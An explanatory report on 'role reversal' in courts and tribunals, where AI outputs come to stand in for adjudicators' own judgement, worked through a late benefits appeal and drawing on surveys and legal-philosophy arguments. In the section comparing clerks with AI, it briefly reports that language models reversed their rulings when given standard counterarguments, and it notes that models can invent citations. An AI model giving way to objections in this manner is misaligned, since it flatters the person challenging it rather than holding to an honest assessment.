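# Role reversal between human adjudicators and AI systems, and its effect on professional judgement

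## What adjudicators decide and where AI systems enter their work

Adjudicators are people with the authority to decide disputes or claims under a set of rules. They include judges, tribunal members, arbitrators and the officers who rule on asylum and benefit claims. A growing number of courts and agencies use AI systems for part of this work. Some systems estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Others summarise the file, recommend an outcome or write the first draft of a ruling. In this report, "output" means whatever the system gives the adjudicator.

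Courts that adopt AI systems usually present them as help. For example, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promises in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that AI will support but not replace judicial decision-making in England and Wales. Role reversal is the opposite arrangement, in which the system in effect decides and the human checks, completes or signs the decision. It can happen without anyone intending it, and the signed decision may look exactly as it did before. To tell whether it has happened, one needs a fairly exact idea of what the adjudicator's job was originally.

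### The parts of a decision

For example, an agency stops a man's disability benefit, and he appeals 24 days after the deadline. He says that he spent three weeks of the appeal period in hospital, that he reads little English, and that someone at the local office told him over the phone he had longer than he did. His daughter visited him in hospital most days. An adjudicator has to decide whether the appeal can go ahead.

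Under the US Social Security Administration's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (1980), whether the agency accepts a claimant's late request for review depends on whether he had "good cause" for the delay. According to the agency's *Extension of Time for Filing*, a field office, an administrative law judge or the Appeals Council decides, depending on which has jurisdiction. In many countries a tribunal member would decide, and that term fits this example well enough.

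The member has to find the facts: when he was in hospital, how ill he was, whether the phone call took place, and whether he is telling the truth about it. She also has to identify the law, meaning the rule itself and any guidance or earlier decisions on it. The rule requires her to consider what kept him from filing on time, whether the agency misled him, whether changes in the law confused him, and whether any physical, mental, educational or linguistic limitation hindered him. It gives nine examples of circumstances where good cause may exist and expressly allows for others.

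Applying the rule to the facts is difficult. One of the nine examples is a serious illness that prevented the claimant from making contact in person, in writing, or through a friend or relative. This man had a relative at his bedside most days, which may count against him, but perhaps the daughter knew nothing about the letter, or he was too ill to think of it. Another example is wrong information from the agency, but his own account may be the only evidence of the phone call.

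The rule does not fully settle the matter. One careful member could find good cause on these facts and another could find none, and both decisions might well survive an appeal. This freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes is called discretion. Lawyers sometimes keep the word for an express power to choose, such as picking a sentence within a range, and would call the good-cause question one of applying a standard, but the practical position is much the same. Discretion has limits, so the member may not ignore the hospital records or refuse the man because she is tired of late appeals.

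Last, she gives reasons. The man learns why he won or lost, and anyone reviewing the decision can see what she relied on.

In practice these steps overlap. A member who starts to write her reasons and finds that they don't hold together will go back to the facts. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) borrow a four-part scheme from research on automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They also note that the parts overlap, since nobody can select the most relevant argument without having found and analysed it. The scheme is still useful because a court can automate one part heavily and another hardly at all.

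Professional judgement is the trained ability to see what matters in a case, weigh it and reach a decision one can defend. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups in 2025 with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One judge described this ability by saying that when logic leads to a result that looks wrong, something has gone wrong with the reasoning, and the judge's job is to notice. In the good-cause case, the member uses professional judgement to recognise that the daughter's visits are worth asking about at the hearing.

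Subjectivity here means the adjudicator's standing as the one who judges, which involves forming a view, acting on it and answering for it. It does not mean bias or personal taste. Another judge in the same focus groups said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name". A person can keep that responsibility without having formed the view or acted on their own judgement. For example, a member who signs a refusal she never really considered still answers for it, although the view behind it was not hers.

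### Risk scores and language models

In courts, "AI" refers to two quite different kinds of system, which Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) call predictive and generative. Their paper, *JudgeGPT*, compares Brazil, China and the United States, and its first author is a Brazilian federal judge.

The predictive system adjudicators know best is the risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, usually shown as a number or a band. In the simplest versions, developers search the records of many past defendants for facts that went along with reoffending, such as age or the number of earlier convictions, and give each fact a weight. The tool then adds up the weights for a new defendant, and the total corresponds to how often past defendants with similar totals reoffended. Barysė and Sarel recount that COMPAS, a well-known American tool of this kind, caused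 public outrage over racially discriminatory results.

The method behind reoffending scores would also work for late benefits appeals. Someone could estimate the chance that a late appeal succeeds from the number of days late, the type of benefit and whether the claimant has a lawyer. The phone call and the daughter would not affect the estimate unless the designers had included a field for them. Ferrari and colleagues point out that predictive systems cope badly with situations outside established patterns, and the good-cause rule explicitly covers such situations, with "unusual or unavoidable circumstances" as its last example. But they rate spotting time-barred lawsuits among the simplest and least risky uses of such systems. A computer can be left to work out that the man filed 24 days late, but whether the lateness is excusable is a separate question.

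A language model generates text by sampling, piece by piece, from probabilities learned from a very large body of existing writing, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. It can also produce hallucinations, which are statements that sound right but are false, including citations to cases that do not exist. A language model has many more uses than a score. A member could load the whole file, including the hospital letter, and ask for a timeline, a list of relevant decisions, a view on whether the man had good cause, or three pages of reasons for refusing him.

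The kind of output an AI system produces matters for role reversal. An adjudicator who receives a score still has nearly all of the decision to make, and the score is easy to tell apart from the adjudicator's own work. A language model can draft every part of the decision, including the reasons, in prose that looks as if an adjudicator wrote it.

### Four arrangements

How much AI systems do varies widely between courts, and sometimes between judges. Most uses fit one of four arrangements.

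In the most modest one, the system *finds material*. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, feeds the filings into an AI tool before a hearing and gets back a timeline of the case. In the Washington Post article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu quotes him as saying that law clerks would spend between 30 minutes and an hour on the same job. Our tribunal member would open the late appeal and see a timeline showing the date of the agency's letter, the deadline, the hospital admission and the date of filing, perhaps with a list of earlier decisions on illness. She still reads the hospital letter, questions the man and makes up her mind, but she now starts from the timeline. If it leaves out the phone call, she may not think to ask about it.

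People seem most comfortable with machines at the information-gathering stage. When Barysė and Sarel asked 296 people in Lithuania how much automation would give the fairest result, respondents favoured a moderate level for acquiring information and lower levels for every later stage. The UK judges' views differed slightly. Those who hear appeals, where the facts are already settled, would gladly give up the tedious work of setting them out. But a judge who mostly handles county court cases told Solovey and colleagues that finding the facts was the main part of the job and should be left to humans. The survey respondents and the judges were probably picturing different tasks, since collecting the documents about a phone call is different from deciding whether the call happened.

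In the next arrangement the system *advises*, giving a view on the case in the form of a score, a recommendation, or an opinion on whether an argument stands up. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court that is testing such tools, told Wu that the court can ask for an analysis of the law in the parties' pleadings and learn whether a point has good law behind it. Rodriguez sometimes asks for the weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. For the tribunal member, the screen might show "good cause not shown: claimant had regular contact with a relative". She now has to assess both the man's case and the system's opinion of it, and the order in which she sees them may matter a good deal.

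When the system *drafts*, it writes all or part of the decision. Courts in Brazil and China already use such systems. It makes a large difference whether the adjudicator decides before or after seeing the draft. Rodriguez, Patterson and Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, all told Wu that they decide the outcome themselves before asking for a draft, which they then edit. A member working that way would decide that the man had good cause, tell the system so and correct the draft. A member who opened the file to find a finished refusal would have the different job of editing it, and to grant the appeal she would have to discard it and start again.

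In the last arrangement the system *decides first and a human reviews*. The system refuses the late appeal, and the member sees the refusal afterwards, perhaps in a queue with 40 others. On the scale that Barysė and Sarel use, the computer may wait for a human's approval before it acts, give the human a limited time to veto, or act at once and allow an override later. At each of these settings, the member's question changes from whether the man had good cause to whether anything is wrong with the refusal. A hurried reviewer can answer the second question without forming a view about the man.

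The four are ordered by how much work the machine does, not by how dangerous they are, because a system that does less work can still have more influence. A one-line recommendation that the member reads before she opens the file could shape the result more than three pages drafted to her instructions after she has decided. Role reversal is easiest to see where the machine decides first, but the effect is much the same when an adjudicator always follows the machine's advice.

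### How many judges use these tools

The best evidence on American federal judges' use of AI comes from a Northwestern University survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, including Judge Rodriguez, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

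Judges counted as having "used" AI if they reported using any of the 12 products named in the questionnaire, even "rarely". The products ranged from ChatGPT to the AI features inside the legal database Westlaw. Excluding the 19.6% of judges who used them only "rarely", 42% used AI at least monthly. The judges were also unsure what counted as using AI. On a later question, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had answered "never" for every product. Fifteen judges chose that answer after reporting that they used at least one product, and three of them had reported using one every week.

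The tasks judges used AI for are more relevant to role reversal than the headline figure. Legal research was the most common, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 4.5% said they used AI to inform decisions, and 1.8%, or two judges, to make them. Another 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases. At the end of 2025, most federal judges who reported using AI were using it to find material. Their staff may have been using it for more, since judges reported somewhat higher use by others in their chambers and a few said they did not know what their clerks were doing.

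The survey's response rate was 22.3%, with 112 judges answering and 390 not. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but that covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that the judges who didn't reply differ from those who did. About 69 of the judges who replied had used an AI tool, so the true share in the sample could range from 14%, if none of the others had used one, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but Jaitley and colleagues say they cannot tell which way the error runs, because enthusiasts may have been keener to reply or users may have preferred to keep quiet. "Over 60%" is a fair description of the judges who answered and a rough guide to the rest, but it is hardly a guide to appeals judges, only six of whom replied.

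Later surveys of different groups point to wider use. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (August 2026), produced with the National Center for State Courts, covers 116 judges and staff in American state and local courts. About half of the judges and law clerks use AI for legal research. Just over 10% of all respondents said their court had built AI into its operations, so most of this use is by individuals on their own initiative. The sample is small and mixed, and Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to courts.

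In Brazil, by contrast, Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that 84% of 1,041 judges surveyed by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, said they use AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024. Changes in the questions may account for some of the increase, but it is too large for them to account for all of it. The tasks also differ, with 67.3% of the users having AI draft procedural documents and 66.1% having it summarise case files. Nearly all the judges surveyed (97.1%) said they always review what the tools produce, but their caseload limits the time they have to do so. Ferrari and colleagues put the average at more than 2,000 closed cases per judge per year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day, which leaves about 56 minutes for each ruling in an eight-hour day, including hearings.

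## Telling advice from displaced judgement: the argument step by step

The case for worrying about role reversal has several steps, and its critics usually reject one of them while accepting the others. (The similar term "role-reversibility", the idea that whoever judges should also be liable to judgement, belongs to a separate argument.) The steps are:

1. *Own judgement.* When the law gives a decision to an adjudicator, it requires her to find the facts, weigh them and reach a conclusion herself.
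2. *Influence.* An AI output that she sees before she has made up her mind affects what she notices in the case and how much weight she gives it.
3. *The easy course.* A heavy caseload, deadlines and habit make it easier to adopt the output than to work through the case, so in time she usually adopts it.
4. *Conclusion.* She therefore keeps the authority to decide but loses most of the judging.

The premise about the adjudicator's own judgement is a conceptual claim about what adjudicating is, so no experiment could refute it, although a legislature could make it irrelevant by handing some decisions entirely to machines. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, takes a strict view of what the premise requires. He thinks judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess credibility, and write the essential parts of their decisions.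 A committee that advises New York's courts is less strict about writing. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), it told judges that they may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

It matters who does the judging partly because people expect the deciding court itself to have produced an adequate justification, as Re points out in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024). A clever lawyer might later supply a good argument for refusing the late benefits appeal, but that doesn't help much if the tribunal member who refused it never had the argument in mind. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), think the respect we owe to judges depends heavily on their work as gatekeepers of knowledge and givers of reasons, and that opaque systems can erode both.

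McCormack (2026), a former chief justice of Michigan, gives the premise less weight. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, she writes that people who end up in court only want their problems solved. She doesn't deny that judges should judge, but she objects that commentators worry about the quality of a judge's deliberation while litigants wait more than a year for any ruling.

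The premises about influence and the easy course need evidence. The influence premise is trivial in a weak form, since any document a member reads will affect what she notices. The argument works only if the effect is large, which experiments on reliance can help to settle. How easy it is to adopt the output will vary a great deal between courts. A Brazilian judge with under an hour for each ruling is in a different position from a member of the UK Supreme Court. The argument mostly does not apply, at least as far as the draft is concerned, to a judge who settles the outcome before asking for a draft, as the three American judges quoted in the Washington Post say they do.

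There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Influencing a judgement is different from replacing it, and someone has to define where influence becomes replacement.

### A second decision-maker

Ji Weidong, a law professor in Shanghai, set out a version of the argument in *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2020), before the current language models existed. Some Chinese courts were then promoting software that generated judgments automatically and used data on other cases to correct judges' errors.

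In Ji's view, a court that works this way has two decision-makers, the judge and the company that builds the software and processes its data. The line between their powers blurs, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the result. A judge who wants to avoid responsibility for a difficult ruling can rely more on the software.

Officially, the generated judgment is only a reference text that the judge still has to review and correct, but Ji doubts that this will last. Chinese caseloads were growing by double-digit percentages every year, the law set rigid time limits for trials, and people have a certain inertia, so Ji expects judges to rely heavily on the reference text "sooner or later". Lawyers' arguments at the hearing would then count for less, and so would appeals. Defects in old judgments would carry over into new ones, and courts would lose one way of recognising new rights,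 which is by deciding unusual cases.

This is a forecast, and Ji doesn't give the most useful figure, which is how often judges changed the drafts. Ji strongly supports software that only reduces the burden of searching and helps judges avoid omissions. Ji also admits that corruption and inconsistent rulings had given judicial discretion in China a bad name. The president of a district court in Shandong defended its sentencing software by saying that local judges often abused their discretion, so part of the software's purpose there was to take some of the judging away from judges.

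The idea of a second decider needs some adjustment for language models. Someone had to write the rules in a sentencing program, but a language model may count regular contact with a relative against a late claimant even though probably no engineer ever decided that it should. *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024) offers a description that fits better. It argues that AI leaves the amount of judgement in a legal decision about the same and moves it to other places, such as the choice of system, the wording of the question and the accompanying instructions. Coan and Surden call this the law of conservation of judgment.

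In the late-appeal case, then, the second decider may be the agency official who wrote the tool's standing instructions. If the official told the tool to check whether the claimant had help available, that instruction might change the outcome of hundreds of cases, all involving claimants the official will never meet.

### Who takes the blame

Ji worries that judges will use the machine to avoid responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that a person will take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense.

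One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made things worse, but they had acted on wrong information from a control room that other people designed, in a plant whose managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009.

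A benefits officer with 40 machine-made refusals to review in a morning is in much the same position as those operators. She didn't write the summaries of claimants she works from or set her own target, but she puts her name on the results. The concept fits judges less well when they choose their own tools. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, mentions federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who had to withdraw rulings after over-relying on automated systems. A judge runs her own chambers, so it seems fair to blame her for the work they produce.

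An example from Fourneret and Yvert (2020) suggests that Ji and Elish can both be right, since the same system can shield judges who follow its advice from blame and expose those who don't. *Digital Normativity* reports that Belgian courts use algorithms to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after early release. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits another crime, critics can say that she ignored something more objective than her own opinion. If she follows the advice and turns out to be wrong, she has an excuse.

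That gives adjudicators a reason to take the easy course even when they have enough time. But fear of blame only influences them if somebody might find out about the mistake. A released prisoner who reoffends may well make the news, whereas a man whose late appeal was wrongly refused may give up, and then nobody is blamed for the refusal.

### When the output is accurate

California judge Karin Schwartz (2026) argues in *The art of judging in the era of AI* that better AI systems could make the problem worse. She calls the danger "discretion flattening", which happens when AI analysis makes one of several permissible outcomes look like the only one.

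Her example is a system that makes no mistakes. It finds the right authorities, summarises the facts correctly, sets out the competing arguments and recommends a result that the law allows. But it also turns considerations that pointed in different directions into a tidy line of reasoning that leads to one conclusion. The judge may then fail to notice that the law left her a choice. Or she may know she has a choice and still be anchored, meaning the answer she saw first pulls her own answer towards it. She considers fewer possibilities than if she had started from the file.

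Schwartz names "good cause" as one of the standards that leave this kind of room for judgement. The rule on late appeals lists what the tribunal member must consider, but it doesn't tell her how much weight to give each consideration, and no formula could supply the correct weights. Schwartz writes, "The weighing was the judging." If the system has already done the weighing, the member can check whether the result is lawful, and she will find that it is.

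So the premise about influence holds even when the system is right. A very good output gives the reader little reason to look further, whereas invented cases would make her wary.

Schwartz doesn't point to any actual rulings that AI has flattened, and it is hard to see how she could. Each one would be lawful, well argued and safe on appeal. The effect would only show up over many cases, for example if members who used to disagree about hospital stays all began to rule the same way soon after a new tool arrived. Even then, a defender of the tool could call that an improvement. The essay is best read as a description of something to look for. (Schwartz used legal AI tools in researching and developing it, and discloses this in a note at the end.)

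### Evidence or instruction

The argument can use an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to get from influence to replacement. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's, and his account relies on what he calls pre-emptive reasons.

We weigh most reasons together with others. If a friend recommends a restaurant, I consider that along with the price and the distance. A pre-emptive reason excludes other reasons from the weighing. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me*, quotes Raz as saying that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the directive is a reason to do what it requires, whatever that is, and it comes with a second reason not to act on the other considerations for or against.

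Pre-emption can apply to only some of a person's reasons. If a manager tells an employee to do one job before another, the employee may think the other order would be more efficient, but that no longer counts as a reason to choose it. If the job is dangerous, the danger may still count, because the manager's authority might not extend to ordering dangerous work.

An AI system that a court has brought in to help resembles what the encyclopedia calls a theoretical authority, such as a doctor whose diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. It has no authority to direct anyone. Role reversal begins when an adjudicator treats its advice as an order.

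Suppose the tribunal member opens the late appeal and the screen shows "good cause not shown: claimant had regular contact with a relative". If she treats this as evidence, she weighs it alongside the hospital letter, the man's limited English and the phone call. At the hearing she asks the daughter whether she knew there was a deadline. She might then decide either way, and if she refuses the appeal, she has still made the decision herself.

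She could also treat the message as settling the matter. The hospital letter is in the file, and she may read it, but it can't change her decision, because she has stopped asking whether the man had good cause. She refuses him because the system found none. If the message had been "good cause shown", she would have let the appeal go ahead on the same papers.

Whether a member would have ruled differently on different advice is only a rough test of displaced judgement. In a close case, good advice can properly tip the balance, so a member who weighed everything carefully might also have ruled the other way if the advice had been different. An observer looking at a single case may be unable to tell this member from one whose judgement was displaced.

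Some pre-emption is harmless. If the system reports that the man filed 24 days late, the member can accept that without counting the days herself, because counting them doesn't require her judgement. Whether pre-emption is harmful depends on which considerations the output replaces, and whether she is meant to weigh them under the law.

Raz's distinction doesn't cover everything that worries Schwartz. A conscientious member could read the whole file and defer to nobody, but still start from the message about the relative. If she then spends the hearing on the daughter's visits and the phone call never comes up, she hasn't excluded any reason, so by Raz's test her judgement is intact. Yet she has judged only part of the case the man brought. Morison and Harkens (2019) warned of something similar in partly automated justice, arguing that keeping a human judge doesn't avoid the problems of full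 automation once an algorithmic frame of reference has entered the judging. One therefore has to ask which considerations the member had in view, as well as whether she weighed them herself.

Raz's theory can also support the other side. He thinks the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow it than if they decide for themselves. If an AI system handled good-cause cases better than tired tribunal members do, perhaps the members should let it pre-empt their own weighing of the reasons. That seems right for the 24 days, but it is less clear what "better" would mean for the rest of the case. Where the law would accept a ruling either way, there may be no correct answer for the system to be closer to. Some lawful rulings may still be wiser than others, but someone has to judge which ones.

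### Clerks, experts and counsel's drafts

A retired appellate justice asked ChatGPT to imitate his style, found the result "not bad" and was horrified. McCormack replied that each of his objections applies equally to law clerks and staff attorneys, who draft memos and tentative rulings every day for judges to revise and sign. She says that American courts have worked this way for over a century and that nobody calls it an abdication.

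The history supports her view. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, recounts that Justice Horace Gray of the US Supreme Court hired the first law clerk and paid him with his own money, and that Congress began to fund clerks for the justices in 1886. Today a federal appeals judge can have four clerks. Re says that clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of judicial opinions, and calls the results "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else wrote and the judge endorsed afterwards.

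Relying on a clerk and relying on an AI system are alike in many ways. In both cases, the judge reads an analysis she didn't produce and may sign prose she didn't write, and she can do either with or without thinking. A judge who signs whatever her clerk gives her has stopped judging, even though no software is involved. So the fact that someone or something else wrote the draft can't alone show that judgement has been displaced.

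Still, the precedent gives some cause for concern. Re notes that Supreme Court opinions grew longer and more alike, with more citations, once the justices had clerks and laptops. Ehrlich describes a California appeals court in Riverside that sends the parties a tentative opinion before they argue the case. He likes the practice, but he has heard the justices discuss "what the tentative says" as though none of them had helped write it. He thinks a court like that could move to AI drafts quite smoothly. His account could also mean that research attorneys were already doing some of the judging there.

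The judge answers for the ruling whether a clerk or an AI drafted it, and the clerk remains anonymous, so there is little formal difference in *accountability*, which critics of AI drafts usually raise. The difference is greater inside chambers. The judge chose her clerk, can ask why the memo skips the phone call, and can stop relying on the clerk if the answers are poor. She can question a language model as well, but its answers may be less useful. When Coan and Surden had two models decide a pair of famous constitutional cases and then gave them standard counterarguments, both models consistently reversed their decisions. Those were 2024 models, and newer ones may reverse less readily. But a model that still gives way at the first objection isn't much use as an adviser, just as a clerk who did so wouldn't be.

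A clerk may also notice things that nobody asked about. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel, a judge, describes giving an AI tool detailed instructions for a neutral memo on a new case. The memo was careful and well organised. Then his law clerk told him she thought the case was moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide, and she was right. Schlegel admits that he could add a check for mootness to the instructions, but he thinks there will always be another question that no one thought to include. This is one story about one tool, so I wouldn't treat it as strong evidence of a permanent limit of the technology, but it is a better argument for keeping a second human reader in chambers.

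*Uniformity* is the difference that holds up best. Clerks vary, and most work for one judge for a short time, so a clerk with an odd view of hospital stays affects one set of chambers. A single AI system could bring the same view to every tribunal in the country. Using several systems might not help much. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found far more disagreement among people than among models, and the models' answers converged even across different model families, settings and prompts. Models do sometimes disagree, as when Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the constitutional ban on quartering soldiers in private homes would stop a state governor from moving in, and got opposite answers. But that was one question put to two older models, and models could still agree much more often than people do.

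Uniformity is attractive because the man with the late appeal could fairly complain if his benefits depended on which member picked up his file. But the shared view may be a bad one. If every tribunal gives too much weight to visits from relatives, hospital patients with attentive families will lose everywhere, and there will be few conflicting decisions to alert an appeal court. Ji feared something close to this for the development of the law.

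Schwartz answers the clerk objection by appealing to *perceived authority*. She concedes that a forceful memo can also narrow a judge's sense of her options, but says people tend to trust an analysis more when they think it comes from a machine. She cites experiments from 2019 in which people followed advice more closely if they believed an algorithm had produced it. Judges may not react the same way to a draft ruling, and a judge who has read about invented citations may well trust the machine less than her clerk. The point is more convincing for official risk scores, because critics can hold a score on the record against a judge who departed from it, whereas a clerk's memo normally stays in chambers.

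A more practical difference is that the other side can challenge an expert witness's opinion, and the judge knows whose interests a lawyer's proposed order serves, whereas the parties may never see an AI system's output. They don't usually see a clerk's memo either, so this doesn't distinguish AI from clerks. A court could fix the problem by disclosing the output. Ehrlich imagines a court that does so and asks counsel what the analysis got wrong. That would suit a good appellate lawyer, but it would be much harder on a man who reads little English and has no lawyer, because he would have to argue against a finished refusal.

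The last difference is volume. A judge with two or three clerks can only delegate as much as the clerks have time to write, and AI removes that limit. Ehrlich, who broadly favours AI drafting, sees a danger that a court which adopts it for lack of time may also be too busy to check the drafts.

McCormack would say that AI drafting should be compared with courts as they are. She mentions a single mother whose motion has sat unread in a pile for 14 months, so no judge has exercised any judgement on it. This is a serious point, and the answer depends on what courts do with the time they save. If judges spend it reading, AI drafting could lead to more real judging than there is now. If the court instead raises each judge's quota, the mother will get her ruling sooner, but possibly without a judge having thought about her motion.

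## Deciding which questions must stay with a human: the ethical arguments

If a legislature let a computer rule on late benefits appeals, a tribunal member who signed whatever it produced would no longer be neglecting her job. Since the law can change what the job requires, anyone who brings AI into a court or agency has to ask which questions ought to stay with a human, regardless of what the law currently says.

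Most writers on this question discuss machines that replace judges outright, but their arguments also matter where a human still signs the decision. If the member signs a refusal without considering it, the man who spent three weeks in hospital is in much the same position as if the tribunal had no members.

### What judges know

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote one of the first chatbots while at MIT, called the question a monstrous obscenity.

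Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and might sometimes make correct ones, but he thought they would always do so on grounds that no human being should accept. In his view, some decisions call for wisdom as well as information. People get their wisdom from living a human life, in which they depend on others, fall ill and know that they will die. A computer doesn't live such a life, so he thought we shouldn't give it those decisions even if its answers are good.

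McCarthy reviewed the book and stood by his question, but he wanted it to say "eventually tell" and preferred to limit it to things that one person can reliably teach another. That limit makes his position quite strong. An experienced tribunal member can teach a new colleague to ask how ill a claimant was and who else knew about the letter, and she could put the same advice in a computer's instructions. Anything she can't teach is hard to check for in anyone, including the colleague.

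Language models make the question look rather dated. Nobody had to tell them what judges know, because they learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had lived human lives. A model can produce a sensitive paragraph about three weeks in hospital. Weizenbaum might well have kept his view, since he objected to the grounds of the decision, not its quality. But anyone who shares his objection has to explain what is wrong with the grounds when the decision is good, and later writers have offered several explanations.

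### Being liable to judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be subject to judgement. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, so she decides with a sense of "there but for the grace of God", and the verdict is a case of people ruling themselves. Nobody can prosecute a computer, so its verdict would come from outside the community that has to live under the law. They therefore write that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

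A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, adds that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automated judgements of guilt or "trustworthiness".

One objection is that the reversal is often only theoretical. A salaried tribunal member who reads English well is unlikely ever to lose a disability benefit because she misunderstood a letter. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives a more general reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that democracies need role-reversibility while humans do the judging, but thinks it is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. If the point is to stop adjudicators from being harsher than they would want others to be with them, an agency might get the same protection by testing a system's rulings against what ordinary people would accept for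 themselves.

How far this reply succeeds depends on the purpose of role-reversibility. If the purpose is to produce careful and moderate decisions, a substitute may well exist. But a machine, however well tested, is no substitute if the purpose is for citizens to judge one another. This second view is most plausible for a criminal conviction, which expresses the community's condemnation, and much less plausible for a ruling on a filing deadline.

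Role reversal can also defeat the ideal of being judged by someone who is subject to the law, while appearing to respect it. An adjudicator who signs 40 machine-made refusals in a morning is subject to the law, but she has not judged the claimants.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

The rule of law demands consistency, among other things, so it may seem an odd basis for defending human judges. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, deliberately chooses a version of it that favours machines. This "thin" version, which draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is a list of formal requirements. For example, laws must be clear, public and reasonably stable, and officials must follow them. An AI system doesn't get tired or take bribes, so it might follow the law more closely than people do.

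Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, would accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and courts, likewise tells people to look at the machine's results, not at how it reaches them. Tasioulas replies that *conforming* to a rule, which is enough for Volokh, differs from *complying* with it. A member who decided each late appeal by tossing a coin, and by luck always reached a lawful result, would conform to the good-cause rule without complying with it.

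Tasioulas thinks this leaves out values that belong to the process, among them answerability. An answerable decision-maker can explain the decision as her own, defend it to the person it affects and take the blame if it was wrong. He opens with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One dashes between slaves, prescribing without listening or explaining. The other talks to his free patients and their friends, and doesn't prescribe until the patient agrees. Even if both prescribed the same medicine, the free patient would have received something the slave had not. Tasioulas concludes that replacing a judge with AI loses something of value that a comparison of results won't show, though he doesn't rule out doing so.

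Ebrahimi Afrouzi goes further in a separate paper. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) claims that AI judges would be defective even if their rulings were identical to those of good human judges. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In any legal system worth having, a ruling needs a rationale of the right kind as well as the right outcome. It may be a bad rationale, but it must at least try to justify the outcome.
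2. AI systems reach their outputs through statistical correlations.
3. A correlation can explain or predict an outcome, but it doesn't try to justify one.
4. So an AI system can't give a valid ruling, however accurate it becomes.

He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts every judgment word for word from patterns in earlier texts. The monster rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the only true answer is that certain characters tend to follow certain others in certain documents, and Tom could reasonably leave without paying. The same monster would be acceptable as an economist, because a market forecast needs no moral or legal justification.

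Readers who have used a language model will probably object to the second and third steps. If Tom asks a current model why he should pay, he will get the right kind of answer, about the contract and the unpaid debt. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that correlations still produced both the ruling and the answer. But if the process that actually led to the decision is what matters, human judges have to pass the same test. An experiment with federal judges, described below, suggests that they don't always pass it.

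Answerability requires that somebody with authority over the case has formed a view of it and can defend that view. It seems to withstand this objection better than Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim about correlations, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what goes on inside a model or a judge.

### Attention to the particular person

Legislators can't foresee every case, so every general rule will sometimes produce an injustice. In law, equity is the power to soften a rule in such a case, and mercy is leniency on compassionate grounds. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge whom Tasioulas quotes, has described a widespread fear that AI will be incapable of either.

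The argument for keeping a human here is that somebody has to notice when a person's case is unusual, and that the person deserves to have somebody look. Hearings seem to change minds. Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, says in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), a published conversation, that she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence.

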